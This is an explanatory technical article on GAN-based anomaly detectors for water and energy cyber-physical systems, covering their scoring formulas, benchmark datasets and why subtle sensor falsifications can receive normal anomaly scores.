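# Why GAN-based anomaly detectors in cyber-physical systems miss subtle manipulation of sensor data

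## Cyber-physical systems, their sensor data and generative adversarial networks

A cyber-physical system is a physical process, such as a water plant, a power grid or a car, that computers measure through sensors and control through pumps, valves and motors. An anomaly detector is a program that reads the measurements as they arrive and raises an alarm when they stop looking like normal operation. Some researchers build these detectors from generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks that learn the patterns in a dataset by competing with each other. GAN-based detectors often catch large disturbances with few false alarms but miss small falsifications carefully chosen by an attacker.

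*What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports a series of cyberattacks on US water systems, which Iran-linked groups are suspected of carrying out.

### One water plant

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), is a small working version of a city water treatment plant that produces 5 gallons (about 19 litres) of filtered water a minute. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes its six stages. In the first stage, raw water enters a tank. The second measures the water's quality and adds chemicals, the third pushes it through fine membranes, and the fourth destroys leftover chlorine with ultraviolet lamps. The fifth removes inorganic impurities by reverse osmosis, and the sixth stores the treated water.

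Every stage runs on a control loop. In the terms used by NIST, the US standards institute, a sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target and sends commands to actuators, the devices that change the process. Each stage of SWaT has one programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer. In the first stage, a level sensor measures how full the raw-water tank is, a motorised valve lets water in and a pump moves it to the next stage.

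The supervisory computer, or SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, sits above the six controllers and lets operators watch the whole plant. A database called the historian logs every sensor value and actuator state once a second. The anomaly detectors discussed here read this stream and have no other information about the water, so if someone alters the values on their way to the supervisory level, the detectors work from the altered values.

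A falsified sensor reading can cause physical damage. In one attack that Goh and colleagues staged, a level sensor in the third stage appeared to report a nearly full tank. The controller responded correctly to this reading by keeping a pump running, while the real level fell below the low mark. If the attack had continued long enough, it would have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

### Why detectors learn from normal operation

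Plants do not have enough recorded attacks to train a classifier to tell attacks from normal operation. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) point out in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* that genuine faults are rare and that the few on record seldom cover the ways a system can fail. Deliberate attacks are scarcer still, and plant owners are often reluctant to share their recordings.

Even a detector trained on a good collection of attacks may miss a new one. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) retrained published machine-learning detectors for industrial networks, which had reported detection rates above 99%, with one type of attack left out of the training data, and then tested them on that type. For some types, the detection rate dropped to between 3.2% and 14.7%. The detectors had largely learned to recognize the attacks in their training data and had learned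 little about what makes operation abnormal.

Most researchers working on plant sensors therefore train detectors on nominal data alone, meaning sensor and actuator readings from normal operation, and treat any departure from them as suspect. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a detector tested on SWaT, follows this standard practice. Kus and colleagues note that detectors trained only on harmless data generally detect fewer attacks and raise more false alarms than classifiers do on attacks they were trained on. The approach also relies on the nominal recording being clean and covering everything the plant normally does.

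### A game between two networks

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) introduced the GAN in *Generative Adversarial Nets* as a way to produce realistic synthetic data, and tested it on images of digits and faces. For sensor data, the GAN imitates windows, which are short stretches of consecutive readings from all sensors, each treated as one item. The generator turns random numbers into a synthetic window. The discriminator receives a real or synthetic window and estimates the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side forcing the other to improve.

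A single formula states the contest:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real window, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of such windows in the nominal data, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many draws. $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that $x$ is real, so the first term increases as the discriminator gives real windows probabilities closer to 1. In the second term, $z$ is the list of random numbers, drawn from a fixed distribution $p_z$, and $G(z)$ is the synthetic window the generator makes from it. This term increases as $1 - D(G(z))$, the probability the discriminator assigns to that window being synthetic, approaches 1. Each logarithm is zero when the discriminator assigns probability 1 to the correct label, and falls without limit as that probability approaches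 0.

Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise $V$ and the generator's to lower it. Suppose the discriminator gives a real window a score of 0.9 and a synthetic one a score of 0.2. With natural logarithms, $V$ is about −0.11 − 0.22 = −0.33. If the generator improves until its window scores 0.6, the second term drops to −0.92 and $V$ to about −1.02. The generator can influence only the second term because it doesn't affect the real windows.

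The training algorithm updates the discriminator for one or more steps on a batch of real and synthetic windows, then updates the generator once, and repeats. Early on, when the synthetic windows are poor and easy to reject, the second term gives the generator almost no gradient to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest having the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which leads to the same end point. The generator can collapse onto a few outputs and lose the variety of the real data if it gets too far ahead of the discriminator.

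For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has an exact form:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of synthetic windows. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with unlimited capacity the game has one solution, in which $p_g$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$. The discriminator then outputs one half everywhere, and $V$ stands at −log 4, about −1.39. Real networks have limited capacity and come with no such guarantee.

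The GAN training objective does not refer to attacks. The discriminator learns to separate real windows of sensor data from generated ones, and using it to separate normal windows from attacked ones is a second step that needs its own justification. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) took that step for water plants in *MAD-GAN*, with a detector that uses both the generator and the discriminator.

### Counting hits and misses

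A detector gives each window an anomaly score, higher for less normal windows, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Comparing the alarms with the true labels gives four counts, which the table shows for an invented example of 1,000 windows, 120 of them recorded during attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked windows | 72 (true positives) | 48 (false negatives) | 120 |
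| Normal windows | 8 (false positives) | 872 (true negatives) | 880 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real anomalies: 72 of 80, or 90%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm, here 72 of 120, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal windows that raise an alarm, 8 of 880, or 0.9%. F1 combines precision and recall as their harmonic mean,

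$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to 0.72 in the example. Plain accuracy would flatter the detector badly. A program that never raised an alarm would be right about 88% of these windows and useless.

A detector can also fail by raising too many alarms. One that alarmed on every window would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 12% and an F1 of 0.21. Lowering the threshold moves a detector in that direction, so a recall figure means little without the precision or false-positive rate at the same threshold. Li and colleagues still used recall as their main measure because they considered a missed intrusion worse for a plant than a few false alarms.

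Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If only one window in a thousand came from an attack, the detector in the table would have a precision of about 6% at the same recall and false-positive rate.

Detection scores also depend on whether researchers evaluate single time steps or windows. Many use point adjustment, which credits a detector with catching an entire attack if it flags any moment of it, so their F1 scores should not be compared with raw ones. Apartsin and Aperstein recount a finding by earlier researchers that, under this convention, random scores achieve a higher F1 on SWaT than every leading model.

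### SWaT, WADI and BATADAL

Three public data sets carry most of the evidence. Two come from physical testbeds at SUTD, the third from a simulation.

| | SWaT | WADI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Water treatment | Water distribution | Water distribution, simulated |
| Variables | 51 | 103 | 43 |
| Time between readings | 1 second | 1 second | 1 hour |
| Nominal recording | 7 days | 14 days | 1 year |
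| Attacks | 36, over 4 days | 15, over 2 days | 7 for development, 7 for testing |

Goh and colleagues recorded SWaT continuously for 11 days. About half of the 51 variables are sensor values, and the rest are actuator states. The attackers could alter sensor readings on their way to the controllers, and 26 of the 36 attacks targeted a single point in the plant. Most attacks lasted between a few minutes and an hour. *DKD-KAN* (2026), an intrusion-detection paper that uses the same recording, reports that 54,621 of the 449,919 readings in the attack file (12.14%) are labeled as attacks.

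The nominal recording began with empty tanks, and the plant took five to six hours to settle, so Li and colleagues discarded the first 21,600 seconds before training. SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41 attacks, while Goh and colleagues list 36 for the same four days.

WADI (Water Distribution) extends SWaT with a network that carries water to consumers. It takes in treated and raw water, stores it, and supplies six consumer tanks from two elevated reservoirs according to a preset pattern of demand. About 6% of the readings in its attack file were recorded during attacks, half the share in SWaT. Li and colleagues worked with 103 variables, while SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page lists 123 sensors and actuators. In 2019 SUTD removed data from periods when the plant was unstable and issued corrected attack dates, so older and newer results on WADI may not be based on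 exactly the same data.

BATADAL is named after a competition that Taormina, Galelli and colleagues organised and reported in *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (2018). The dataset simulates C-Town, a network modelled on a real medium-sized distribution system, with seven storage tanks and 11 pumps under nine controllers. Its variables are seven tank levels, 12 pressures, and 24 flows and on-off states. Readings are hourly, far less frequent than SWaT's, so a simulated year has only 8,760 readings of each variable.

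In some of the BATADAL attacks, the attacker disturbs the process and also falsifies the readings that reach the supervisory computer to conceal the disturbance. The organisers based half of each entry's score on speed of detection and half on the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate (one minus the false-positive rate). An algorithm that always reported an attack would have scored 0.75 out of 1, and one that never reported an attack would have scored 0.25. The organisers deliberately favoured reporting attacks because they judged a missed attack to be more serious than a false alarm.

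### Large and small, accidental and deliberate

In a gross deviation, readings fall far outside the range or pattern of nominal data. One SWaT attack falsified the level of the raw-water tank for 12 minutes and shut off a pump to try to make the tank overflow. The break in the tank's usual cycle is obvious in Goh and colleagues' plot, and the readings took nearly two hours to settle.

A subtle manipulation is a deliberate change small or consistent enough that the readings still resemble normal data. Taormina and colleagues warn that an attacker can tamper with several components while everything stays within historical bounds. They give the example of a large outflow from the tanks at night, which is anomalous only because demand is low at that hour. The same outflow would be unremarkable at noon. Fixed limits on single sensors miss this kind of anomaly, and they also miss a related kind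 described by Apartsin and Aperstein, in which every sensor is within its normal range but the combination of values almost never occurs in normal operation.

A slowly drifting sensor can be as hard to detect as a subtle attack. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, a review of detection methods, count both faults and attacks as anomalies and argue that timely detection matters more to operators than telling the two apart. They cite the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which began with software errors and affected 50 million people. Their priority seems right for running a plant, but judging a detector requires separating faults from attacks. Wear and drift follow the physics of the equipment regardless of which scores raise an alarm, whereas an attacker who knows about the detector can look for changes that it scores as normal. Recall measured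 on faults, or on attackers who ignored the detector, may therefore be a poor guide to how well it detects an attacker who tries to evade it.

The attacker's knowledge limits how far such a search can go. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and may, for example, know the architecture but not the trained parameters. An adaptive attack also takes into account the defences added to the system. NIST recommends testing defences against strong adaptive attacks because defences that looked sound against weak attackers have repeatedly failed against better ones. The SWaT attacks are not such a test, since Goh and colleagues designed each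 one around a point of entry, a starting state of the plant and an intended physical effect, with no detector to evade.

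## How a GAN-based detector turns sensor readings into an alarm

Li and colleagues built MAD-GAN in 2019, and several later detectors for plant sensors keep its basic design and many of its settings. Its two networks, a generator and a discriminator, are trained on nominal data and then stay fixed. The discriminator estimates how real a new window of sensor readings looks, and a search finds the closest window the generator can produce. MAD-GAN combines the two results into an anomaly score.

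### From readings to windows

Sensors report in different units. A tank level of 800 millimetres would swamp a flow of 2 cubic metres an hour if the networks received both numbers unchanged, so the first step puts all variables on a common scale. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTS-DVGAN*, a later detector that extends MAD-GAN, use

$$x' = 2\,\frac{x}{\max(x)} - 1$$

where $\max(x)$ is the variable's largest value. Readings between zero and the maximum land between −1 and 1. Orvati Nia, Salehi and Peeples (2026), in *Evaluating GAN-LSTM for Smart Meter Anomaly Detection in Power Systems*, look for anomalies in the hourly electricity use of 406 buildings. They subtract each building's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Both figures come from a full year of readings, which a live detector would not yet have.

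MAD-GAN then cuts the number of variables, because recurrent networks are slow with many inputs. It replaces SWaT's 51 variables with five principal components, each a weighted sum of the originals. The weights of the first component make it capture as much of the variation in the data as a single weighted sum can, and each further component captures as much as possible of what remains. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, write this step as

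$$P = \text{PCA}(X_{\text{nominal}}), \qquad X_{\text{reduced}} = X P^{\mathsf{T}}$$

where $P$ holds the weights, one row per component. Their detector, GAN-AD, is the direct predecessor of MAD-GAN. The first five components account for more than 99.5% of the variance in SWaT, and MAD-GAN keeps eight for WADI. The reduction cut training and testing time by more than a third, at the price of discarding any change that the remaining components do not register.

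A sliding window then divides the stream into overlapping pieces. Li and colleagues tried lengths from 30 to 300 readings and moved the window forward 10 readings at a time, so at a length of 30 each reading falls into three windows. MAD-GAN became slow at lengths above 200. GAN-AD had used windows of 120 seconds but kept only the median of every 10 seconds, which left 12 points per window. A median hides any disturbance that affects fewer than half of its readings, so a falsification lasting three or four seconds could be lost before the data reached the networks.

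Both networks are long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM processes a window one reading at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next, so it can learn, for example, that a tank level should rise after a valve opens. The generator has three layers of 100 units and the discriminator has one. The generator's input is a random sequence with 15 numbers for each time step. Researchers call the set of all possible inputs the latent space.

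### Scoring a window

The discriminator needs a single pass through a window $x$ to return $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that the window is real.

The residual takes more work. The generator runs only from random numbers to a window, so there is no direct way to read off which input would produce a given window. MAD-GAN finds one by repeated correction. It starts from a random input $z$, generates $G(z)$, measures the error against the real window, and calculates how a small change to each number in $z$ would affect that error. It adjusts $z$ accordingly and repeats, leaving the generator's own parameters alone. The search minimises

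$$Er(x, G(z)) = 1 - \text{Simi}(x, G(z))$$

Li and colleagues suggest covariance as a simple measure of similarity. This is an odd choice because covariance ignores constant offsets. If a generated tank level rises and falls in step with the real one but is always 100 millimetres too low, it gets the same similarity score as it would at the correct height.

Once the search stops at an input $z^*$, the residual at time $t$ is the sum of the absolute differences over the $n$ components:

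$$\text{Res}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| x_t^i - G(z^*)_t^i \right|$$

A small residual means that the generator, which learned only from nominal data, can nearly reproduce the window.

MAD-GAN adds the two measurements using a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues print the sum as $\lambda\,\text{Res} + (1-\lambda)D(x)$. Under their training objective $D(x)$ is high for normal data, so the printed formula raises the score of normal windows. Their threshold rule does not repair this. It compares the threshold with the cross-entropy between the score and the label 1, which is minus the logarithm of the score and therefore falls as the score rises. That reverses both terms, so the discriminator's term now points the right way and the residual points the wrong way. The error may be a slip of notation that never reached the code. Replacing $D$ with $1 - D$ makes both terms rise as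 a window looks less normal, and the formulas below follow that convention:

$$L_t = \lambda\,\text{Res}_t + (1-\lambda)\,(1 - D(x)_t)$$

Because windows overlap, each moment has several of these losses. MAD-GAN averages them into what Li and colleagues call the DR-score, for discrimination and reconstruction:

$$\text{DRS}_t = \frac{1}{c_t} \sum_{j+s=t} L_{j,s}$$

Here $L_{j,s}$ is the loss at position $s$ in the window that starts at time $j$, and $c_t$ is the number of windows that contain time $t$. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Averaging smooths out chance errors, but the final score can't be computed until the last window containing the reading is complete. With one reading a second, the delay is 20 to 29 seconds for windows of 30 readings and nearly five minutes for windows of 300.

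### A worked example

As an invented example, a tank has three sensors, each read once a minute. The largest values in its nominal data are 1,000 millimetres for the level and 2.5 cubic metres an hour for both inflow and outflow. An attacker has falsified the level reading so that it seems to rise faster than the flows allow. The first component is 0.6 times the scaled level plus 0.8 times the scaled outflow, and the second is the scaled inflow. The window has three readings, $D(x)$ is 0.70 throughout, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

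| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level (mm) | 600 | 650 | 700 |
| Inflow, outflow (m³/h) | 2.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.5 |
| Scaled level, inflow, outflow | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Two components | 0.28, 0.60 | 0.34, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Closest generated window | 0.26, 0.58 | 0.27, 0.60 | 0.28, 0.61 |
| Residual | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Loss | 0.170 | 0.185 | 0.215 |

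In minute 3, the scaled level is 2 × 700/1,000 − 1 = 0.4, and the first component is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.40. The generator has never produced such a fast rise and reaches only 0.28 for the first component. The two components differ from their generated values by 0.12 and 0.01, which gives a residual of 0.13. The loss is 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.215.

If the threshold is 0.24, this window alone would not raise an alarm. But if the window moves forward one reading at a time, minute 3 also falls into the next two windows, where its losses are, say, 0.245 and 0.290. The three losses average 0.25, so the detector raises an alarm, but it would have missed the attack with a threshold of 0.26.

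The sign of the discriminator term matters. A normal window with a residual of 0.03 and a $D(x)$ of 0.90 has a loss of 0.065, far below the attacked reading's 0.215. If the loss used $D$ instead of $1 - D$, the normal window would score 0.465 and the attacked reading 0.415, so the detector would rank the normal window as more anomalous.

### Discriminator, residual or both

A designer can also use either half of the score alone, but each half needs its own threshold. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 leaves only the discriminator score, which is 0.30 for minute 3, and setting it to 1 leaves only the residual, which is 0.13.

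Scoring with the discriminator alone is fast because it needs no search. *Quantum enhanced ensemble GANs for anomaly detection in continuous biomanufacturing* (2025) scores this way and discards the generator after training. A single discriminator learns only the boundary between normal data and the output of one particular generator, so the paper uses an ensemble of discriminators to make detection more robust. None of the discriminators shows which sensor caused the alarm.

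A residual can indicate which sensor is anomalous if the detector calculates it on the original variables, but only a mixture of sensors if the detector first reduces the data to principal components. USAD, a detector that adversarially trains two autoencoders (networks that compress a window and rebuild it), scores windows by reconstruction error alone.

Combining the discriminator's score with the generator's residual seems sensible, since the discriminator may rate a window as realistic even though the generator reproduces it poorly, or the reverse. Results conflict on which score contributes more. FID-GAN, a 2021 detector, did best on SWaT and WADI with the combined score, and there the residual alone beat the discriminator alone. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one.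 Sun and colleagues compared the same two scores in FID-GAN and MAD-GAN and found the discriminator ahead. Differences between training runs could explain this, as MAD-GAN's recall swings widely from one pass through the training data to the next. In both comparisons, the combination did at least as well as the better of the two scores, so it is the safer choice when a designer can't predict which will be stronger.

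The two terms also need comparable scales. $1 - D$ never exceeds 1, but a residual summed over many variables has no upper limit and can dominate the score, whatever weight $\lambda$ appears to give $1 - D$. *Quantum Gated Recurrent GAN with Gaussian Uncertainty for Network Anomaly Detection* (2025) rescales both terms to between 0 and 1 before adding them. Its residual averages only the largest squared errors, so a large error in one variable is not hidden by small errors in many others. This should work better for attacks on a single point, like most of those in SWaT, than for manipulation spread thinly over many sensors.

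*SAGEGAN* (2026), a detector for malware converted into images, subtracts the discriminator's logit, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, from the residual, so its score also rises for less normal inputs. The logit can still rank inputs when the discriminator is confident about nearly all of them. If $D$ falls from 0.999 to 0.99, $1 - D$ changes by only 0.009, while the logit drops from about 6.9 to 4.6.

### Replacing the search with an encoder

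The search for the closest generated window has to start over for every window. With MAD-GAN's shortest windows, it adjusts 450 numbers, 15 for each of 30 time steps. Each round of adjustments requires running the generator forwards and then backwards to work out the corrections. An LSTM must process the time steps in order, which limits how much of this work a computer can do in parallel. Orvati Nia and colleagues still use such a search, with 300 rounds per window, or about nine million rounds for their 30,076 test windows. They list this amount of computation among their detector's limitations. If a plant starts a new window every 10 seconds, the detector must finish each search in about that time or fall steadily behind.

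FID-GAN replaces the search with an encoder, a third network that runs in the opposite direction to the generator. The encoder $E$ takes a window and returns an estimate of the input that would produce it, so the residual becomes the difference between $x$ and $G(E(x))$. Training takes place in two stages. The GAN comes first, as in MAD-GAN, and its generator then serves as the second half of an autoencoder. This second stage adjusts the encoder and generator to minimise

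$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i - G(E(x))_i\right)^2}$$

over nominal windows. An engineer can therefore add an encoder to an existing GAN without training the whole system again. At detection time, one pass through the encoder and one through the generator do the work of the entire search.

*Detecting Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a summary from ÉTS, the Montreal engineering school where some of FID-GAN's developers work, reports that FID-GAN runs at least 5.5 times faster than MAD-GAN. The summary also describes the discriminator's term as the probability that a sample is an anomaly, which matches $1 - D$. The heavy training happens in the cloud, while the detector runs on computers near the plant to shorten the delay further. ALAD, a GAN-based detector without recurrent layers, was faster than FID-GAN but less accurate on WADI.

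FID-GAN was also more accurate than MAD-GAN on both water datasets, even though an encoder estimates the generator's input only once and a search can keep improving its estimate. One possible reason is that the search fits each window individually, including attacked ones, and a closer fit means a smaller residual. An encoder is trained only on nominal windows and may fit an attacked window badly, which makes the attack easier to detect. The comparison changed other parts of the detector as well, so it does not isolate this effect.

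### MTS-DVGAN

Sun and colleagues designed MTS-DVGAN to detect attacks that closely resemble nominal data. It keeps MAD-GAN's windows of 30 readings, its five and eight principal components and its 15-dimensional latent space, but trains an encoder together with the GAN. The encoder is variational, meaning it returns a mean and a spread for each latent number. The generator takes a random draw from the resulting distribution as input. Training pulls these distributions towards a standard bell curve so that the latent space has no large gaps.

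The generator is trained to match the "feature centre" of the real data, rather than to make the discriminator classify its windows as real. The feature centre is the average activity in one of the discriminator's inner layers over a batch of windows. Sun and colleagues introduced this training objective to steady the training and to stop the generator from collapsing onto a few outputs.

Their main addition is a second encoder and generator that share all their weights with the first pair. These receive copies of the nominal windows with slight random jitter and rescaling, and training penalises two distances:

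$$\lVert z - z_{\text{aug}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \tilde{x} - \tilde{x}_{\text{aug}} \rVert^2$$

where $z$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the latent numbers and reconstruction of the original window, and $z_{\text{aug}}$ and $\tilde{x}_{\text{aug}}$ are those of its altered copy. Sun and colleagues expect this to pack normal windows closely together and push abnormal ones away. The two distances do only the first of these things, since training involves no abnormal windows. They also teach the encoder to treat a slightly changed window as equivalent to the original. That is helpful against sensor noise, but it could work against the detector if an attacker's change is about as small as the jitter.

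F1 on SWaT fell from 79.9% to 77.7% without the altered copies, to 76.9% without the encoder, and to 79.0% without the feature-centre loss. These drops are small compared with the swings of nearly 10% in recall on SWaT that Sun and colleagues report from one training pass to the next, so they are weak evidence that any single component helps.

The anomaly score is again a weighted sum, $\lambda L_D + (1-\lambda)L_R$, where $L_D$ is the discriminator's loss and the residual $L_R$ is a mean squared error. Sun and colleagues try every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keep the best. They write that $\lambda = 1$ leaves only the residual, but in their formula it leaves only the discriminator's loss. Anyone rebuilding the detector should follow the formula.

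### A Wasserstein GAN for energy systems

Badakhshan and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI-Enhanced Real-Time Anomaly Detection in Integrated Energy Systems*, which appeared in print in March 2026, monitor the voltage where a local energy system joins the main grid. The local system combines batteries, wind, solar and thermal generation. Their detector is a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator gives each window an unbounded score where an ordinary GAN would give a probability. Training minimises

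$$\mathbb{E}[D(G(z))] - \mathbb{E}[D(x)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\lVert \nabla D(\hat{x}) \rVert - 1)^2\right]$$

for the discriminator. The first two terms widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated windows. The best achievable gap equals the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, and it gives the generator a useful direction even when its windows are still poor. The last term, with weight $\gamma$, is a penalty that keeps the slope of $D$ close to 1 at points $\hat{x}$ between real and generated windows.

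This limit on the slope makes training more stable, but it also restricts how much a small change in the input can change the discriminator's score. If the slope never exceeds 1, a manipulation that moves a window by a distance of 0.05 can change its score by at most 0.05.

The window's length is inversely proportional to the signal's recent variance, so a volatile voltage gets shorter windows than a steady one. An encoder and the generator reconstruct each window, and the error $\varepsilon$ is the Euclidean distance between the window and its reconstruction. Elsewhere in the paper, Badakhshan and Zhang instead describe the error as the difference between the generator's forecast of the next window and the actual readings.

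They combine the error with the discriminator's score by multiplication, in essence as $D(x)(1 - \varepsilon)$, and treat a value close to zero as a sign of an anomaly. Turned round so that higher means less normal, this becomes

$$1 - D(x)(1-\varepsilon) = (1 - D(x)) + D(x)\,\varepsilon$$

For minute 3 of the worked example, the result would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.13 = 0.39. Unlike a weighted sum, this formula lets either signal alone push the score to its maximum. It works only if $D$ and $\varepsilon$ both lie between 0 and 1. Wasserstein scores and Euclidean distances are not limited to that range, so they must be rescaled first. The paper's detection algorithm gives a simpler rule that flags a window if either measurement crosses its threshold.

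Badakhshan and Zhang tested the detector on 240 simulated cases, half of them containing falsified signals. It caught 116 of the 120 falsified signals and raised seven false alarms. An older convolutional GAN caught 96 and raised 29 false alarms. When the heat demand on the system also changed during the recording, the detector's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%. In the 240-case test, 94% of its alarms were correct. If only one case in a thousand were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 1.6%.

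### Choosing the threshold

All these designs compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and a modest change in the threshold can affect detection more than the architecture does. Badakhshan and Zhang tested different thresholds on 50 falsified signals and detected 12% of them at 0.7, 46% at 0.4 and 93% at 0.1. This pattern is consistent with a score that is higher for less normal signals, whereas the product they describe is higher for more normal ones.

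Although the networks train on normal data alone, researchers often use labelled anomalies to set the threshold. Orvati Nia and colleagues try a range of thresholds on validation windows and keep the one with the highest F1, so they need to know which windows are anomalous. *SAGEGAN* sets its threshold on a validation set that includes known malware and keeps it for all later tests. FID-GAN uses labelled attacks at an earlier step, to decide which saved version of its networks to keep.

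A plant with no recorded attacks cannot do any of this. Its engineers can run the detector on held-out nominal data and choose a threshold that gives a tolerable number of false alarms. They would then have a fairly good estimate of the false-positive rate but no measurement of recall.

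## Why small deviations get normal scores

Once an engineer has set the threshold on nominal windows, the detector catches a manipulation only if the manipulation raises the anomaly score above its normal range. In a GAN-based detector, small changes often barely move the score, largely because the discriminator's training objective does not measure how unusual a window is.

### What the best discriminator measures

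Goodfellow and colleagues derived the best possible discriminator by writing the objective as one integral over all windows:

$$V(D,G) = \int \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

A discriminator with unlimited capacity can take a different value at every $x$, so it can maximise the expression in brackets at each point separately. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two densities at $x$ and $y$ for the discriminator's output there. The slope of $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ is

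$$\frac{a}{y} - \frac{b}{1-y}$$

which is zero only at $y = a/(a+b)$. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this point is the maximum. Putting the densities back in gives the formula stated earlier, $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$.

$D^*$ depends only on the ratio of the densities. If a window is three times as common in the nominal data as in the generator's output, $D^*$ is 0.75, and it stays at 0.75 if the window becomes a million times rarer in both. A window that almost never occurs in normal operation can therefore look real if the generator produces it even more rarely.

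With a perfect generator the ratio is 1, so $D^*$ is one half wherever the data lie, for common and rare windows alike. Where both densities are zero, the expression in brackets is zero for every $y$, and Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined there. A trained network still returns a number for an attacked window in such a region, but the number depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and nothing in training pushes it towards "abnormal".

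Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, conclude that a discriminator can only detect anomalies similar to what its generator produced during training. They quote Goodfellow's warning that it "is not a generalized detector of weird things". *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) describes this as the common critique of discriminator scores. To address it, *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (2018) introduces ALAD, which ignores the discriminator's output. ALAD instead compares the activity in one of the discriminator's inner layers for an input and for the input's reconstruction, which gave better results.

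Discriminators nevertheless work better in practice than this theory suggests. Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, attribute this to the generator's mistakes. A real generator never matches the data exactly, and its failures, such as shirts with asymmetrical sleeves, serve as examples of anomalies. If they are right, the discriminator's sensitivity depends on where those failures lie, and a discriminator learns little about small deviations when all the failures are far from the nominal data.

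### A generator that spreads too far or not far enough

A single sensor is enough to show the effect. Suppose its standardised nominal readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator produces the same mean with standard deviation $s$. Then

$$D^*(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{s}\exp\!\left[\frac{x^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{s^2}\right)\right]}$$

| Reading $x$ | Nominal density relative to $x = 0$ | $D^*$, $s = 1.2$ | $D^*$, $s = 1.05$ | $D^*$, $s = 1$ | $D^*$, $s = 0.8$ |
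|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.507 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.394 | 0.466 | 0.500 | 0.711 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.233 | 0.409 | 0.500 | 0.910 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.094 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.986 |

A generator whose output is spread slightly too widely ($s = 1.2$) gives a discriminator that works well on large deviations. $D^*$ drops from 0.545 at the centre to 0.094 at four standard deviations, but by only 0.038 over the first standard deviation. Because $D^*$ falls steadily with distance from the centre, thresholding its exact value is equivalent to thresholding that distance. But a trained network only approximates $D^*$, and an error of 0.04 is enough to erase the difference between a reading at the centre and one a standard deviation away.

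The discriminator gets worse at detecting anomalies as the generator improves. At $s = 1.05$, the outlier at four standard deviations already scores 0.333, and at $s = 1$ it scores the same as everything else. Training until the synthetic windows look perfect therefore leaves the discriminator unable to detect anomalies.

No detector could reliably flag a single reading at $x = 1$, since about a third of normal readings lie at least that far from the mean. A window of such readings is easier to flag because the density ratios of independent readings multiply. With 30 independent readings and $s = 1.2$, $D^*$ is about 0.71 for a typical normal window and about 0.02 for a window with every reading shifted by one standard deviation. An optimal discriminator can therefore detect a small, persistent offset if the generator's distribution is wide enough. At $s = 1.02$, the scores for the same two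 windows are 0.50 and 0.36. Successive readings from a real plant are also far from independent, since a tank level hardly changes in a second, so a window of 30 contains much less evidence than 30 independent readings would.

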